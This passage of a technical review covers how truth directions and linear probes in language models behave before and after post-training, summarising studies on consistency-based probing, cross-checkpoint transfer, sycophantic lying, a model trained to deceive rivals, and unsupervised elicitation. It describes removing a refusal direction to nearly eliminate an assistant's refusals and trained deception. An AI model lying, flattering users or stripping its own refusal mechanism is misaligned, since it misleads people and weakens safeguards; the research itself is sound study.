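| T0 | Many tasks written as instructions, including nine of the ten datasets | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |

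Only T0 was instruction-tuned in roughly the modern sense, but UnifiedQA, RoBERTa and DeBERTa had also learned from labelled tasks that involve judging answers, so the results from these four models can't show what pretraining alone supplies. GPT-J, the clearest base model of the six, had the lowest score with this method. Logistic regression on GPT-J's activations reached 78.1%, so they held a good deal of information about the correct answers that the search failed to find.

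In one test that bears more directly on pretraining, Burns and colleagues applied the method to a version of DeBERTa that had learned only to fill in missing words, before its training on sentence pairs. The method classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 71.6% from the model's outputs. So pretraining can produce a signal that the method finds, at least for whether a label fits a review's sentiment. That is much easier to judge than whether a claim is a fact or a popular myth.

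### Why consistency doesn't pick out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe for any yes-or-no property of a question can satisfy the method's test. This contradicts the method's assumption that few features besides truth behave consistently under negation. For example, let *h* be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 if it doesn't, and set *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is zero too. A probe for even-lettered questions therefore scores as well as a perfect probe for truth.

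The second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Given any probe and any alternative way of sorting the questions, we can build a new probe by replacing *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ with 1 − *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻ wherever the two disagree. The new probe sorts the questions according to the alternative and has the same loss (under a corrected version of the loss that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike). The theorems show that a low loss is no reason to think a probe tracks truth, so which probe is found depends on whatever else influences the search. They don't show that training will find a probe constructed this way, or that a linear probe can express it.

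In practice, that was whichever feature stood out most. The team added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and ran the search on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter base model. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed", but their accuracy on the reviews themselves fell to chance.

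The team also tested a more realistic distraction, another person's opinion, by adding "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" to reviews at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the proposed answer. A further experiment ruled out that shortcut by never stating Alice's opinion on the question being tested. The prompt showed her identifying the topics of texts correctly, except for texts about companies, which she mislabeled because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half the probes gave the answer Alice would have given.

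If base models represent what different writers believe, as the persona account suggests, this problem is hard to avoid, because a writer who believes a statement usually rejects its negation. Adding more rules of logic would rule out features that track random words such as "banana" and "shed", but not features that track Alice's opinion or the "what a human would say" feature that worried Burns.

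Farquhar and colleagues also cite earlier experiments by Roger showing that the method doesn't find a unique direction. Roger repeated the search on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to all the previous ones, and average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. Trained probes beat probes pointing in random directions, but the random ones also did surprisingly well, partly because reporting the better of two accuracies lifts any probe above 50%. On new questions, the loss was sometimes higher than 0.2, the loss a probe would get by always outputting 0.4. The probes were often right without being consistent, so consistency can't be the reason they worked.

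The contrast pairs seem to account for most of the accuracy of contrast-consistent search. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which data vary most and ignores consistency, yet when applied to the differences within pairs, it was 97 to 98% as accurate as contrast-consistent search in the original results. Pairing answers removes most of the variation between questions, so the difference between true and false is often the largest one left, though another difference can be larger.

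The objection concerns the search, and not whether the information is there. Logistic regression with labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, including those with distractions. A researcher asking whether pretraining supplies a truth signal can therefore use labels to find it, as long as somebody knows the answers. (The label-free method that Wen and colleagues proposed later searches for a coherent set of answers instead of a direction.)

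### Random weights and wording

Even a probe trained with labels might be learning the task by itself. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, checked for this by replacing all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers. They trained four kinds of probe on statements about which class an animal belongs to, and tested them on held-out statements. The AUROCs were 0.50, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.58 with random weights, and 1.0 for all four probes with the trained weights. The probes couldn't construct a truth direction from an untrained network, so training must have produced the one in the trained model.

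Bao and colleagues credit pretraining, but their comparison with randomized weights can't separate pretraining from post-training, because randomizing the weights removes the effects of both. A chat model would probably give the same result. The reason to credit pretraining is that they name the base version of Llama 3.1, not the Instruct version, though instructions in its unpublished pretraining data may also have contributed.

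The wording of the statements can also reveal the answers. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers on only the words and letter sequences in Marks and Tegmark's statements, without a language model. The classifiers reached 99% accuracy on statements of the form "*x* is larger than *y*", which a classifier can judge well by learning that those with a high first number are usually true. A probe with 99% accuracy on these statements would therefore not be evidence of a truth signal inside the model. On most of the other sets, including the one about cities, the classifiers did little better than chance.

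The transfer results hold up much better under this check.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities and their negations | Negated Spanish translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| Cities | Negated cities | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

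Where the training set included opposite statements, the probes got almost everything right and the wording classifier was useless. In the last row, the wording classifier got every statement wrong because the rule it had learned now gave the opposite answer. The 13-billion-parameter model's probe did almost as badly, and may well have learned much the same rule. Accuracy on held-out statements of the same kind can therefore be almost worthless as evidence of a truth direction. The best evidence is transfer between unrelated topics, with opposites in the training data.

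### Negation and the choice of layer

Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B, succeeded on four in Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, and succeeded on five in Llama 3.1 70B. The results were the same for the chat versions of the three smaller models, but in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct the probes succeeded on all six. The threshold for success was lenient, since it only required an AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that the failures come from the models, not the probes.

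How well a truth probe generalizes may depend partly on the layer it is trained on. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. From layer 4 onward, probes for affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on other affirmative statements. But from layer 4 to layer 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to zero, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both.

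They explain this with two directions. One separates true from false in affirmative statements but reverses under negation, while the other works for both. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more. Bao and colleagues had used layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, which in the Instruct version is in the middle of this change. They chose that layer because it separated true from false best, but the layer where a probe scores highest on the kind of statements it was trained on may not be the layer where it transfers best to other kinds.

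This complicates comparisons between training stages. If fine-tuning moved the change a few layers earlier, a probe at a fixed layer could start handling negation correctly, and fine-tuning would seem to have created a truth direction. Probing every layer of the model before and after fine-tuning would avoid this mistake.

### New topics and harder questions

A probe can also learn the peculiarities of one dataset. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained one on TruthfulQA using Llama 2 7B Chat. It was 82% accurate on other TruthfulQA questions but only 54% accurate, on average, across eight other datasets. Asking the model directly whether each answer was correct was more accurate on those eight datasets, at 63%.

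Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy to about 70% on types of task not in the training data. The variety of the data mattered much more than the amount, and about ten examples from each dataset were enough for good results. This supports the idea of a shared truth direction, but 70% is far below the accuracy on simple statements. The result fits Ying and colleagues' account, in which some truth directions are general and others are specific to one kind of truth.

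Poulis and colleagues tested where a general truth direction stops working by keeping the facts the same and making the judgement harder. A probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" transferred well to negated statements and to pairs of facts joined by "and". It failed on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, even though the model needed no new knowledge to check them. A probe trained on the five-city statements had an AUROC of 0.82. A probe trained on two-city versions, which the model can judge by comparing two facts without counting, had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city statements.

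Arithmetic showed the same limit. Probes did well on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, but much worse on sums with two or three. But a probe trained on the one-operation sums transferred almost perfectly to facts about cities, with an average AUROC of 0.96. Quite different subjects therefore seem to share a direction for claims that the model can check in a single step. Poulis and colleagues used linear probes on only the last token, so the model may represent the truth of harder claims elsewhere or in a form that such probes can't detect.

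### Instructions and context

The same statements can produce different truth directions depending on the text around them. Poulis and colleagues presented statements alone, and again after the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the two resulting directions were almost at right angles through the early and middle layers. Probes trained on the statements alone lost much of their accuracy at some layers when tested with the question included. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions, so the difference came from asking the model to judge the statement. Including the question also helped probes trained on arithmetic transfer to facts.

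Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found an even stronger effect of wording for a different concept, whether a model is being tested. The study used the difference of means, as Marks and Tegmark did. Two directions from the same wording, computed on separate halves of the data, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). Two directions from different wordings had a similarity of only 0.37. More examples of one wording would not reveal this problem, so researchers need to build truth directions from several wordings.

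Context is a further difficulty because some of it should change a model's judgement. "The suspect was in Paris" should seem more likely to be true after a sentence that supports it, but not after one about the weather. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that models take relevant context into account. When the researchers moved a premise along the truth direction, related conclusions moved too. But irrelevant context also shifted statements considerably, so a probe score can change between two prompts even when neither contains anything relevant to whether the statement is true.

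Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how much a paragraph of context turns the truth direction in four models. They found the direction by asking each model to argue for a statement and then against it, and taking the difference between the two sets of activations. The directions with and without context were nearly perpendicular in the early layers. They were closest in the middle layers, around layer 15 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and in some cases moved apart again in later layers. Context that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the direction more than context that agreed with it. The activations were taken just before the model began to write, so these results may partly reflect what it was about to argue.

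All the models in these two 2026 studies of truth directions had been instruction-tuned. That tuning could have made them sensitive to being asked a question, since a base model has had much less training in treating "Is the following correct?" as a request. These results alone don't show whether a base model's truth direction turns as much when the model is asked a question. Running the same prompts on the base versions of Llama and Gemma would be an easy way to find out.

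### When truth and the expected answer coincide

In most training sets for probes, the true answer is also the one a good assistant should give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how misleading this overlap can be. The paper uses a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation.

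A probe trained only on ally trials, where the truth and the prescribed answer are the same, had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials. A probe that tracks the prescribed answer would give this result even if training hadn't taught the model to hide the truth, since with rivals that answer is always the opposite of the truth. When Jayabahu trained a probe on both kinds of trial, its AUROC for the truth was 1.000 on the same activations, so they already contained the information. This second probe also had about twice as many examples. It may only have read a copy of the bit from the prompt, so the experiment provides little evidence about knowledge that a model has to recall.

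Jayabahu found another problem that affects any comparison between checkpoints. He gave Llama 3.1 8B fifteen different instructions to deceive rivals, without changing its weights. He first trained a new probe on the ally trials for each instruction, and the AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. He then trained a probe on just one instruction and applied it unchanged to the other fourteen, which gave AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000. For one instruction, the new probe scored 0.080 on rival trials and the unchanged probe scored 0.986, though both were perfect on ally trials.

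If a researcher trains a new probe at each stage of post-training, a change in score could come from the probe instead of the model. A single probe used at every stage can score lower just because the truth direction has moved. A comparison needs both kinds of probe, trained on statements where the truth and the expected answer sometimes differ.

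## Comparing the same model before and after post-training

Researchers can take a truth direction from a base model and test it on assistants that developers trained from the same weights. If pretraining supplied the direction and post-training kept it, it should also work in the assistants. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared each base model with its developer's assistant, called Instruct, and with an SFT version that other researchers had trained from it on the Tülu data.

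The SFT versions are not earlier stages of the Instruct models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on its own data, so a difference between it and the Tülu SFT version could come from the example answers as well as from preference training. The comparison can separate the effect of pretraining from that of post-training as a whole, but not the effect of preference labels alone.

### Where the models store facts

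The team began with causal tracing, which Marks and Tegmark had used to choose a token and layer. They copied activations from a true statement's run into a false statement's run, one token and layer at a time, and recorded log[P(TRUE)/P(FALSE)] for each. Averaging the results over many pairs of statements gives a map of where the model holds the information that decides its answer.

The maps of the Llama base model and its two descendants had correlations between 0.98 and 0.998 on seven sets of statements. One set consisted of facts from the Tülu fine-tuning data, so the locations stayed nearly the same even for facts that SFT had covered. For Mistral, the correlations were between 0.97 and 0.999, except on negated Spanish translations, where the correlation between the base model and the SFT version was −0.08. That SFT model already gave "TRUE" an average probability of 78% on false statements,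 which left little for the copying to change.

These correlations are hard to interpret without a comparison between unrelated models. The influential tokens were the city, the country and the end of the prompt, and almost any model that can do the task would have to use them. Du and colleagues also set the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing them, which removes many small differences. The statements about cities have the same token layout in Llama and Mistral, so correlating the two base models' maps would show how much agreement to expect without shared pretraining.

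Activations copied from the base models into their post-trained descendants almost always worked, but activations copied in the other direction often failed. The post-trained models can therefore still use the base model's representation of a fact, but they have also developed representations that the base model can't use. Post-training can change how a fact is encoded even when the fact stays at the same token and layer.

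### Using the base model's truth direction in its descendants

For each model, the team computed a truth direction as a difference of means, at layer 12 in Llama and layer 13 in Mistral. The directions from the base, SFT and Instruct versions of Llama had high cosine similarity. The team tested the directions as probes by training on five sets of statements at a time and testing on the sixth. The table gives the accuracies for Llama.

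| Test statements | Base model, own probe | SFT, own probe | SFT, base probe | Instruct, own probe | Instruct, base probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1% | 84.5% | 85.3% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish translations | 97.2% | 98.5% | 98.9% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors' home countries | 92.7% | 92.0% | 93.1% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Classes of animals | 97.2% | 96.0% | 95.6% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Symbols of elements | 92.0% | 94.9% | 97.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
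| Scientific facts | 77.1% | 77.6% | 77.7% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

The base model's probe was at most 2.3 points less accurate than the descendant's own probe, and up to 3.8 points more accurate. In Mistral Instruct, it ranged from 0.2 points less accurate to 4.7 points more accurate. Across both families, the base probe was more accurate in 12 of 18 comparisons. A probe trained on the assistant's own activations has no obvious reason to do worse, so most of these gaps probably reflect how well the five training sets happened to suit the sixth dataset.

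The team left Mistral SFT out of this test because it performed close to random guessing on these statements. The omission matters because the same model had done well on all but one set of statements in the causal tracing. If it answered well and the probes still failed, it would be a counterexample to the main result.

To check that the assistants also use the base model's direction, the team steered them much as Marks and Tegmark had done, but measured the effect against complete certainty. Let *P* be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) over false statements. The effect of making them seem true is

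(*P* after steering − *P* before) / (1 − *P* before)

An effect of 1 means that the model becomes certain that the false statements are true. For statements about cities, the effect in Llama Instruct was 0.88 with the assistant's own direction and 0.90 with the base model's. Suppose *P* is −0.9 before steering, so the model gives "TRUE" a probability of 5% and "FALSE" 95%. *P* can then rise by at most 1.9, to 1. Steering with the assistant's own direction raises *P* by 0.88 × 1.9 = 1.67, to 0.77, and the probability of "TRUE" to 88.6%. Steering with the base model's direction raises *P* by 1.71, to 0.81, and the probability to 90.5%.

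The effects of the two directions differed by at most 0.04 across all six sets and all three descendants tested. The later layers of these assistants therefore respond about as strongly to the base model's direction as to their own.

### Refusal as a contrast

A descendant starts from the base model's weights, so perhaps any direction would transfer. Du and colleagues checked this with refusal, a behaviour that post-training deliberately strengthens. They computed a refusal direction, *r*, as the difference of means between 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones. To make a model refuse, they added *r* to its activations. To stop it refusing, they removed the direction at every layer, replacing the activations *h* with

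*h* − (*r̂*·*h*)*r̂*

where *r̂* is *r* scaled to length 1. They then counted how many of 100 responses began with a phrase such as "I can't". These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

| Direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model's own | 1% | 100% |
| SFT version's | 36% | 98% |
| Base model's | 95% | 8% |

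Removing the assistant's refusal direction almost eliminated refusals, while removing the base model's had hardly any effect. The same two models' truth directions were nearly interchangeable. So sharing weights doesn't guarantee that a direction will transfer, and the truth direction might not have transferred either.

Part of the failure in Llama could come from how Du and colleagues chose the directions. They used the token and layer that worked best for each model, so they read the base model's direction three tokens earlier than the assistant's. In Gemma 2 9B, both directions came from the same token and layer, and the result was similar. Removing the base model's direction lowered refusals only from 98% to 87%, while removing the assistant's own direction lowered them to 0%. But in Qwen 1.5 0.5B, where the token and layer also matched, removing the base direction lowered refusals from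 85% to 13%, compared with 4% for the assistant's own. Du and colleagues count this as a failed transfer, even though removing the base direction eliminated most of the refusals.

Refusal also seems to build on something already present before post-training. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) compared activations in base and chat models and found the chat model's refusal direction already present in the base model, which suggests that fine-tuning repurposes an existing representation. Du and colleagues also cite work by Kissane and colleagues in which a chat model's refusal direction worked in its base model. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in a base model may differ from the one that later controls refusal.

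Transfer therefore has to run both ways before it says much about origin:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The base model's direction works in the assistant | Pretraining supplied the direction and post-training kept it |
| The base model's direction fails in the assistant, but the assistant's works in the base model | The base model already had the assistant's direction, and post-training gave it a new role |
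| Neither direction works in the other model | Post-training created the assistant's direction or changed it a great deal |

Du and colleagues tested truth directions from base models in the assistants trained from them, but not the reverse. Because the base models' directions worked, the reverse test matters less for truth than for refusal, but it could show whether the assistants have truth directions that the base models lack.

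### Falsehoods of different kinds

All six sets of probe statements are plain factual claims, whereas Ying and colleagues looked at five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and added two kinds of lying.

For sycophantic lying, they asked a model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked again with an introduction from a user who claimed expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics, and named an answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer, which Llama 3.3 70B did in 8.5% of cases. They paired each lie with an honest example that had the same question and user biography, but in which the user named the model's original answer.

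In the second kind, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expects false statements instead of true ones, so a probe for truth and a probe for meeting the user's expectations should give opposite results.

The probes that had transferred well among the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on both kinds of lying, little better than guessing. A probe trained on the reversed-expectation statements had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. It usually ranked false statements above true ones, as a probe that tracked the user's expectations would.

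A single probe trained on all these kinds of truth together did well on each of them. So a direction that works for all of them exists, and the narrower probes had failed to find it. Ying and colleagues conclude that truth directions lie on a spectrum, with general and specific ones present in the same model (the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis).

To find general truth directions, they trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another probe on what was left, repeating this several times. The first general direction was 85% accurate on logical statements and 100% on a test in which the model lies about insider trading. To find directions specific to one kind of truth, they removed the general directions and trained new probes on one kind at a time. These probes still did well on their own kind but were close to chance on the rest.

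### Measuring whether two directions agree

The ordinary cosine similarity between two probes turned out to be a poor guide to whether one would work on the other's statements. Across pairs of sets, it accounted for 56% of the variation in AUROC. The problem is that activations vary a lot along a few directions and barely at all along thousands of others, and the ordinary cosine gives them all equal weight. Ying and colleagues used a version called Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights each direction by how much the test activations vary along it:

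cos_Σ(*a*, *b*) = *a*·Σ*b* / √((*a*·Σ*a*)(*b*·Σ*b*))

Here *a* and *b* are the two probe directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This version accounted for 98% of the variation.

The two measures can differ widely. Let *a* = (1, 3) and *b* = (1, −3). The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which suggests that the two probes rank statements very differently. But if the first number in the activations has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or 0.83. The probes would rank most statements similarly, because they differ only in their weight on the second number, which varies much less than the first from one statement to the next.

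Du and colleagues report a low ordinary cosine similarity between the refusal directions of base and post-trained models. For the same reason, this is weak evidence by itself that the directions do different things. The support for that claim comes from their steering results.

### Post-training moves sycophantic lies away

Ying and colleagues also ran their probes on base models. This time they trained the probes on four kinds of truth, leaving out ethical statements, and tested them on sycophantic lies. The AUROC was 0.74 in both the 70- and 8-billion-parameter Llama base models, but 0.62 in the larger chat model and 0.59 in the smaller one. Guessing gives 0.5, so the probes' advantage over guessing was half as large in the larger chat model as in its base version, and more than 60% smaller in the smaller one. The weighted similarity between the factual and sycophantic probes was also lower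 in the chat models.

The result depends somewhat on the method, since the Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same drop only when the team penalized large probe weights much more strongly. The starting score of 0.74 was also not high, so even the base models represented sycophantic lies quite differently from false statements of fact.

The switched answers may not all be lies, either. A user with a PhD in the subject is a reasonable source, so a model that adopts the user's answer may have changed its estimate of what is correct. In that case, a factual probe should not mark the new answer as false. If post-training made models give more weight to what experts tell them, the AUROC would fall even if no truth direction had moved. The similarity between probes would also fall, because the sycophancy probe would have to rely on something other than truth to tell the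 two groups apart. Repeating the experiment with users who say they are only guessing would help separate the two explanations.

### How both results can hold

Du and colleagues found that post-training preserves the truth direction, while Ying and colleagues found that it reorganizes how models represent truth. These findings are compatible because the two groups compared different pairs of directions. Du and colleagues compared the base model's direction for plain facts with its counterpart in the post-trained model. Ying and colleagues compared the direction for facts with the direction for sycophantic lies, first within the base model and then within the post-trained model.

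Suppose the factual direction is (1, 0) both before and after post-training, and the sycophantic direction moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.2, 0.98). Comparing the factual direction before and after gives a similarity of 1, which suggests no change. Comparing the factual direction with the sycophantic one gives 0.6 before post-training and 0.2 after. The simplest way to combine the two papers is that post-training kept the factual direction and moved the sycophantic one away from it, but this is an inference. A direct test would train both probes on the base model and apply them, unchanged, to the chat model.

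*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) suggests how this could happen. The paper examines attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a user's stated opinion began to influence the end of the prompt around layer 12, but the model retrieved its answer only from layer 17 onward. Disabling a small set of early heads that carry the opinion removed most of the agreement with it and barely affected accuracy on questions without an opinion. Registering an opinion and retrieving an answer therefore depend on largely different heads, so training could make a model more responsive to a user's claims without changing how it retrieves facts. The tests used post-trained models, so they don't show whether post-training did this.

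Post-training may also add truth-related features. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) uses a crosscoder, a tool that learns one dictionary of features from a base model and its chat version together and shows which features belong to only one of them. Two of the features specific to the chat model activate when a user provides false information. These features may well depend on a truth signal from pretraining, since detecting a user's mistake requires some indication of what is true. But a feature that tracks whether the user is wrong is of little use in a base model.

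### Why the general direction steers poorly

If post-training preserves a truth direction that assistants use, we might expect the most general one to be the best for steering. Ying and colleagues found the opposite. They took 1,024 factual questions and paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They then steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured how much the correct answer's lead changed:

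lead = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the correct answer's lead over the wrong one by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, multiplying the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 1.05 and 0.93 respectively. They were larger, at about +0.10 and −0.11, when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer. The specific directions worked by making wrong answers less likely, and they mostly strengthened answers that were already right.

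Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the model's answers. The mixture would include the sycophancy direction, which lowered the lead even more than the general one. A direction can therefore be good for detecting falsehoods even if it doesn't affect the model's answers.

Du and colleagues report much larger steering effects, 0.6 to 0.9, but on an easier task. Their prompt contained the statement, and the model only had to choose between "TRUE" and "FALSE". In Ying and colleagues' test, the model had to favour one name over another, so a direction that only made it say "TRUE" would not have helped.

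### What similarity proves about origin

In the first column of Du and colleagues' table, probes on the base model's own activations are 77 to 97% accurate, which is evidence that truth signals exist before post-training. The transfer results show that the signal survives post-training. They can't show which part of the base model's training produced it, and they don't rule out that feedback could create a similar signal in a model that lacked one.

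Some similarity is also expected because post-training is so short. The Tülu 3 fine-tuning set has 939,344 conversations. If they averaged 1,000 tokens each, the set would contain less than a billion tokens, compared with 5.93 trillion in Olmo 3's pretraining. Fine-tuning on so little text probably won't change a direction unless changing it helps the model fit the new data.

Results for properties other than truth suggest how much similarity is normal. They also show that a representation can stay nearly the same while the behaviour connected with it changes. Laubrock trained probes to detect whether a person or an AI had written a German text, then transferred them between the base and final versions of six models. When the probes were applied to the activations of the text itself, the average loss in *d′* was at most 0.15, but the models' own answers to the same question became worse on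 average from base to final version. Du and colleagues identified ten neurons in each model as regulating how confident its predictions are. At least eight of the ten were the same before and after post-training, although post-trained models are known to differ in confidence from their base models.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared directions for whether a model is talking to a real user or being evaluated, before and after post-training. In Olmo 3, the cosine similarity between the base model's direction and the post-trained versions' directions was 0.72 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 for the larger one. These values are high, since two random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of a model like Llama 3.1 8B would usually have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero. The similarity among the SFT, DPO and final versions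 was at least 0.998, so nearly all of the change in direction happened during SFT. SFT also clearly improved how well the direction separated the two kinds of prompt, so post-training can make a real difference even when the direction stays similar to the base model's.

### Prompts and simple statements

The meaning of the truth directions depends partly on how Du and colleagues obtained them, and their paper gives two different accounts. According to the main text, the prompts contained four labelled examples, and the model was about to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE". The appendix instead describes computing the directions from the statements alone and using the examples only for steering.

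If the examples were in the prompt, the directions might partly represent the answer the model was about to give, which was Christiano's worry about probes. The examples would also have taught the base model the task, so it would already have been behaving more like an assistant when the two models were compared. The similarity would then show that both models prepare to output the word "TRUE" in much the same way. If the appendix is right, the directions come closer to representing the statement itself.

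The statements used for the probes were also simple, and none of the six sets was negated. In two base models, Laubrock's probes for plain statements about cities ranked negated statements the wrong way round. SFT reversed this ranking for the same kind of probe. Converted to AUROC, the score on negated statements rose from 0.18 to 0.69 in OLMo 2 and from 0.16 to 0.98 in Apertus. Both models had answered the plain statements almost perfectly at every stage, so a comparison limited to plain statements would have found little change and missed the reversal.

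The choice of layer may make this worse. Du and colleagues probed Llama at layer 12. Poulis and colleagues report that, at this layer in the Instruct version, the general truth direction and the direction that reverses under negation are about equally strong. A probe trained there on affirmative statements can rely on both, so its accuracy on those statements might hardly have changed even if post-training had strengthened one direction and weakened the other.

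The similarity between checkpoints also depends on which token the researchers probe. In Laubrock's models, probes transferred less well between checkpoints when they used the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms. In the upper third of the network, moving a truth or hotel-review probe typically lowered its *d′* by 0.5 to 1.1, although one model's truth probe for negated statements lost nothing. Du and colleagues used a layer well below the upper third, so their results provide little evidence about how the last layers turn a truth signal into an answer.

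### The rise on city facts

One result in Du and colleagues' table suggests that post-training can change how a model represents truth. On statements about cities, a probe trained on the Llama base model was 81.1% accurate on that model and 95.9% accurate on the Instruct model. The probe was the same in both cases, so the improvement must come from the activations. Accuracy on the Tülu version rose only to 85.3%, so the gain depends on how developers post-train the model.

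The base model already had this direction after pretraining, but post-training seems to have made true and false statements about cities easier to separate along it. The gain was smaller on the other sets. Averaged over all six sets, the accuracy of the base model's probe rose from 89.5% on the base model to 93.2% on Instruct. In Mistral, accuracy on cities rose only from 93.8% to 95.8%.

Post-training may have raised the probe's accuracy on cities only by shifting its scores. Du and colleagues' probe classifies a statement as true when *w*·*h* is above zero, with no adjustable offset. If the base model's scores for city statements were all somewhat too high or too low, many statements would be misclassified even if true ones scored higher than false ones. Shifting all the scores could then raise accuracy without separating true statements from false ones any better. AUROC depends only on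 the ranking of the scores, so such a shift would not change it. Computing AUROC from the same activations would therefore show whether post-training had sharpened the distinction between true and false.

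## Drawing truth judgements out of a base model without human labels

A probe trained on labels can show that a base model's activations separate true statements from false ones, but not that the model can use this difference to judge a claim. A more demanding test has the base model judge claims without being shown any correct answers. If it does about as well as the same model trained on correct labels, the labels only helped the model express judgements it could already make.

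This reasoning fails if something else in the procedure reveals the answers, or if the base model's pretraining data already included labels of this kind. A failure doesn't show that the model lacks the judgement, since the method may have missed it. A success shows that pretraining can supply the judgement, but not that a particular assistant got its judgement that way.

### What the search looks for

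Wen, Ankner and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. ICM starts with a few thousand unlabelled claims, each followed by the words "I think this Claim is", and searches for the set of "True" and "False" labels that fit together best according to the base model. The team then fine-tunes the model on the labelled claims or puts them in its prompt as examples.

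The main part of the score is mutual predictability. The method hides one label, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and records how likely the model finds the hidden label. It does this for every label and adds up the logarithms:

*P*(*D*) = sum over all claims of log P(label of this claim | all the other claims and labels)

Here *D* is the whole set of labelled claims. The score is high when the labels follow a single pattern that the model can pick up from the examples. Unfortunately, "everything is true" is also such a pattern. The method therefore counts contradictions, *I*(*D*), using a simple rule, for example that two different answers to the same mathematics problem can't both be correct. The full score is

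*U*(*D*) = α × *P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*)

The team started with α = 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search was rejecting too many labels.

### An example with four claims

Take two popular myths and their corrections:

- A: The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon.
- B: The Great Wall of China is not visible from the Moon.
- C: People use only a tenth of their brains.
- D: People use much more than a tenth of their brains.

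A and B must have different labels, and so must C and D. The probabilities in this table are invented, and for simplicity all four labels in a set have the same probability. The formula for *I*(*D*) counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

| Labels | Probability of each label given the other three | *P*(*D*) | *I*(*D*) | *U*(*D*) with α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections true (B and D) | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
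| Myths true (A and C) | 0.80 | −0.89 | 0 | −44.6 |
| One myth and one correction true (A and D) | 0.50 | −2.77 | 0 | −138.6 |
| Everything true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

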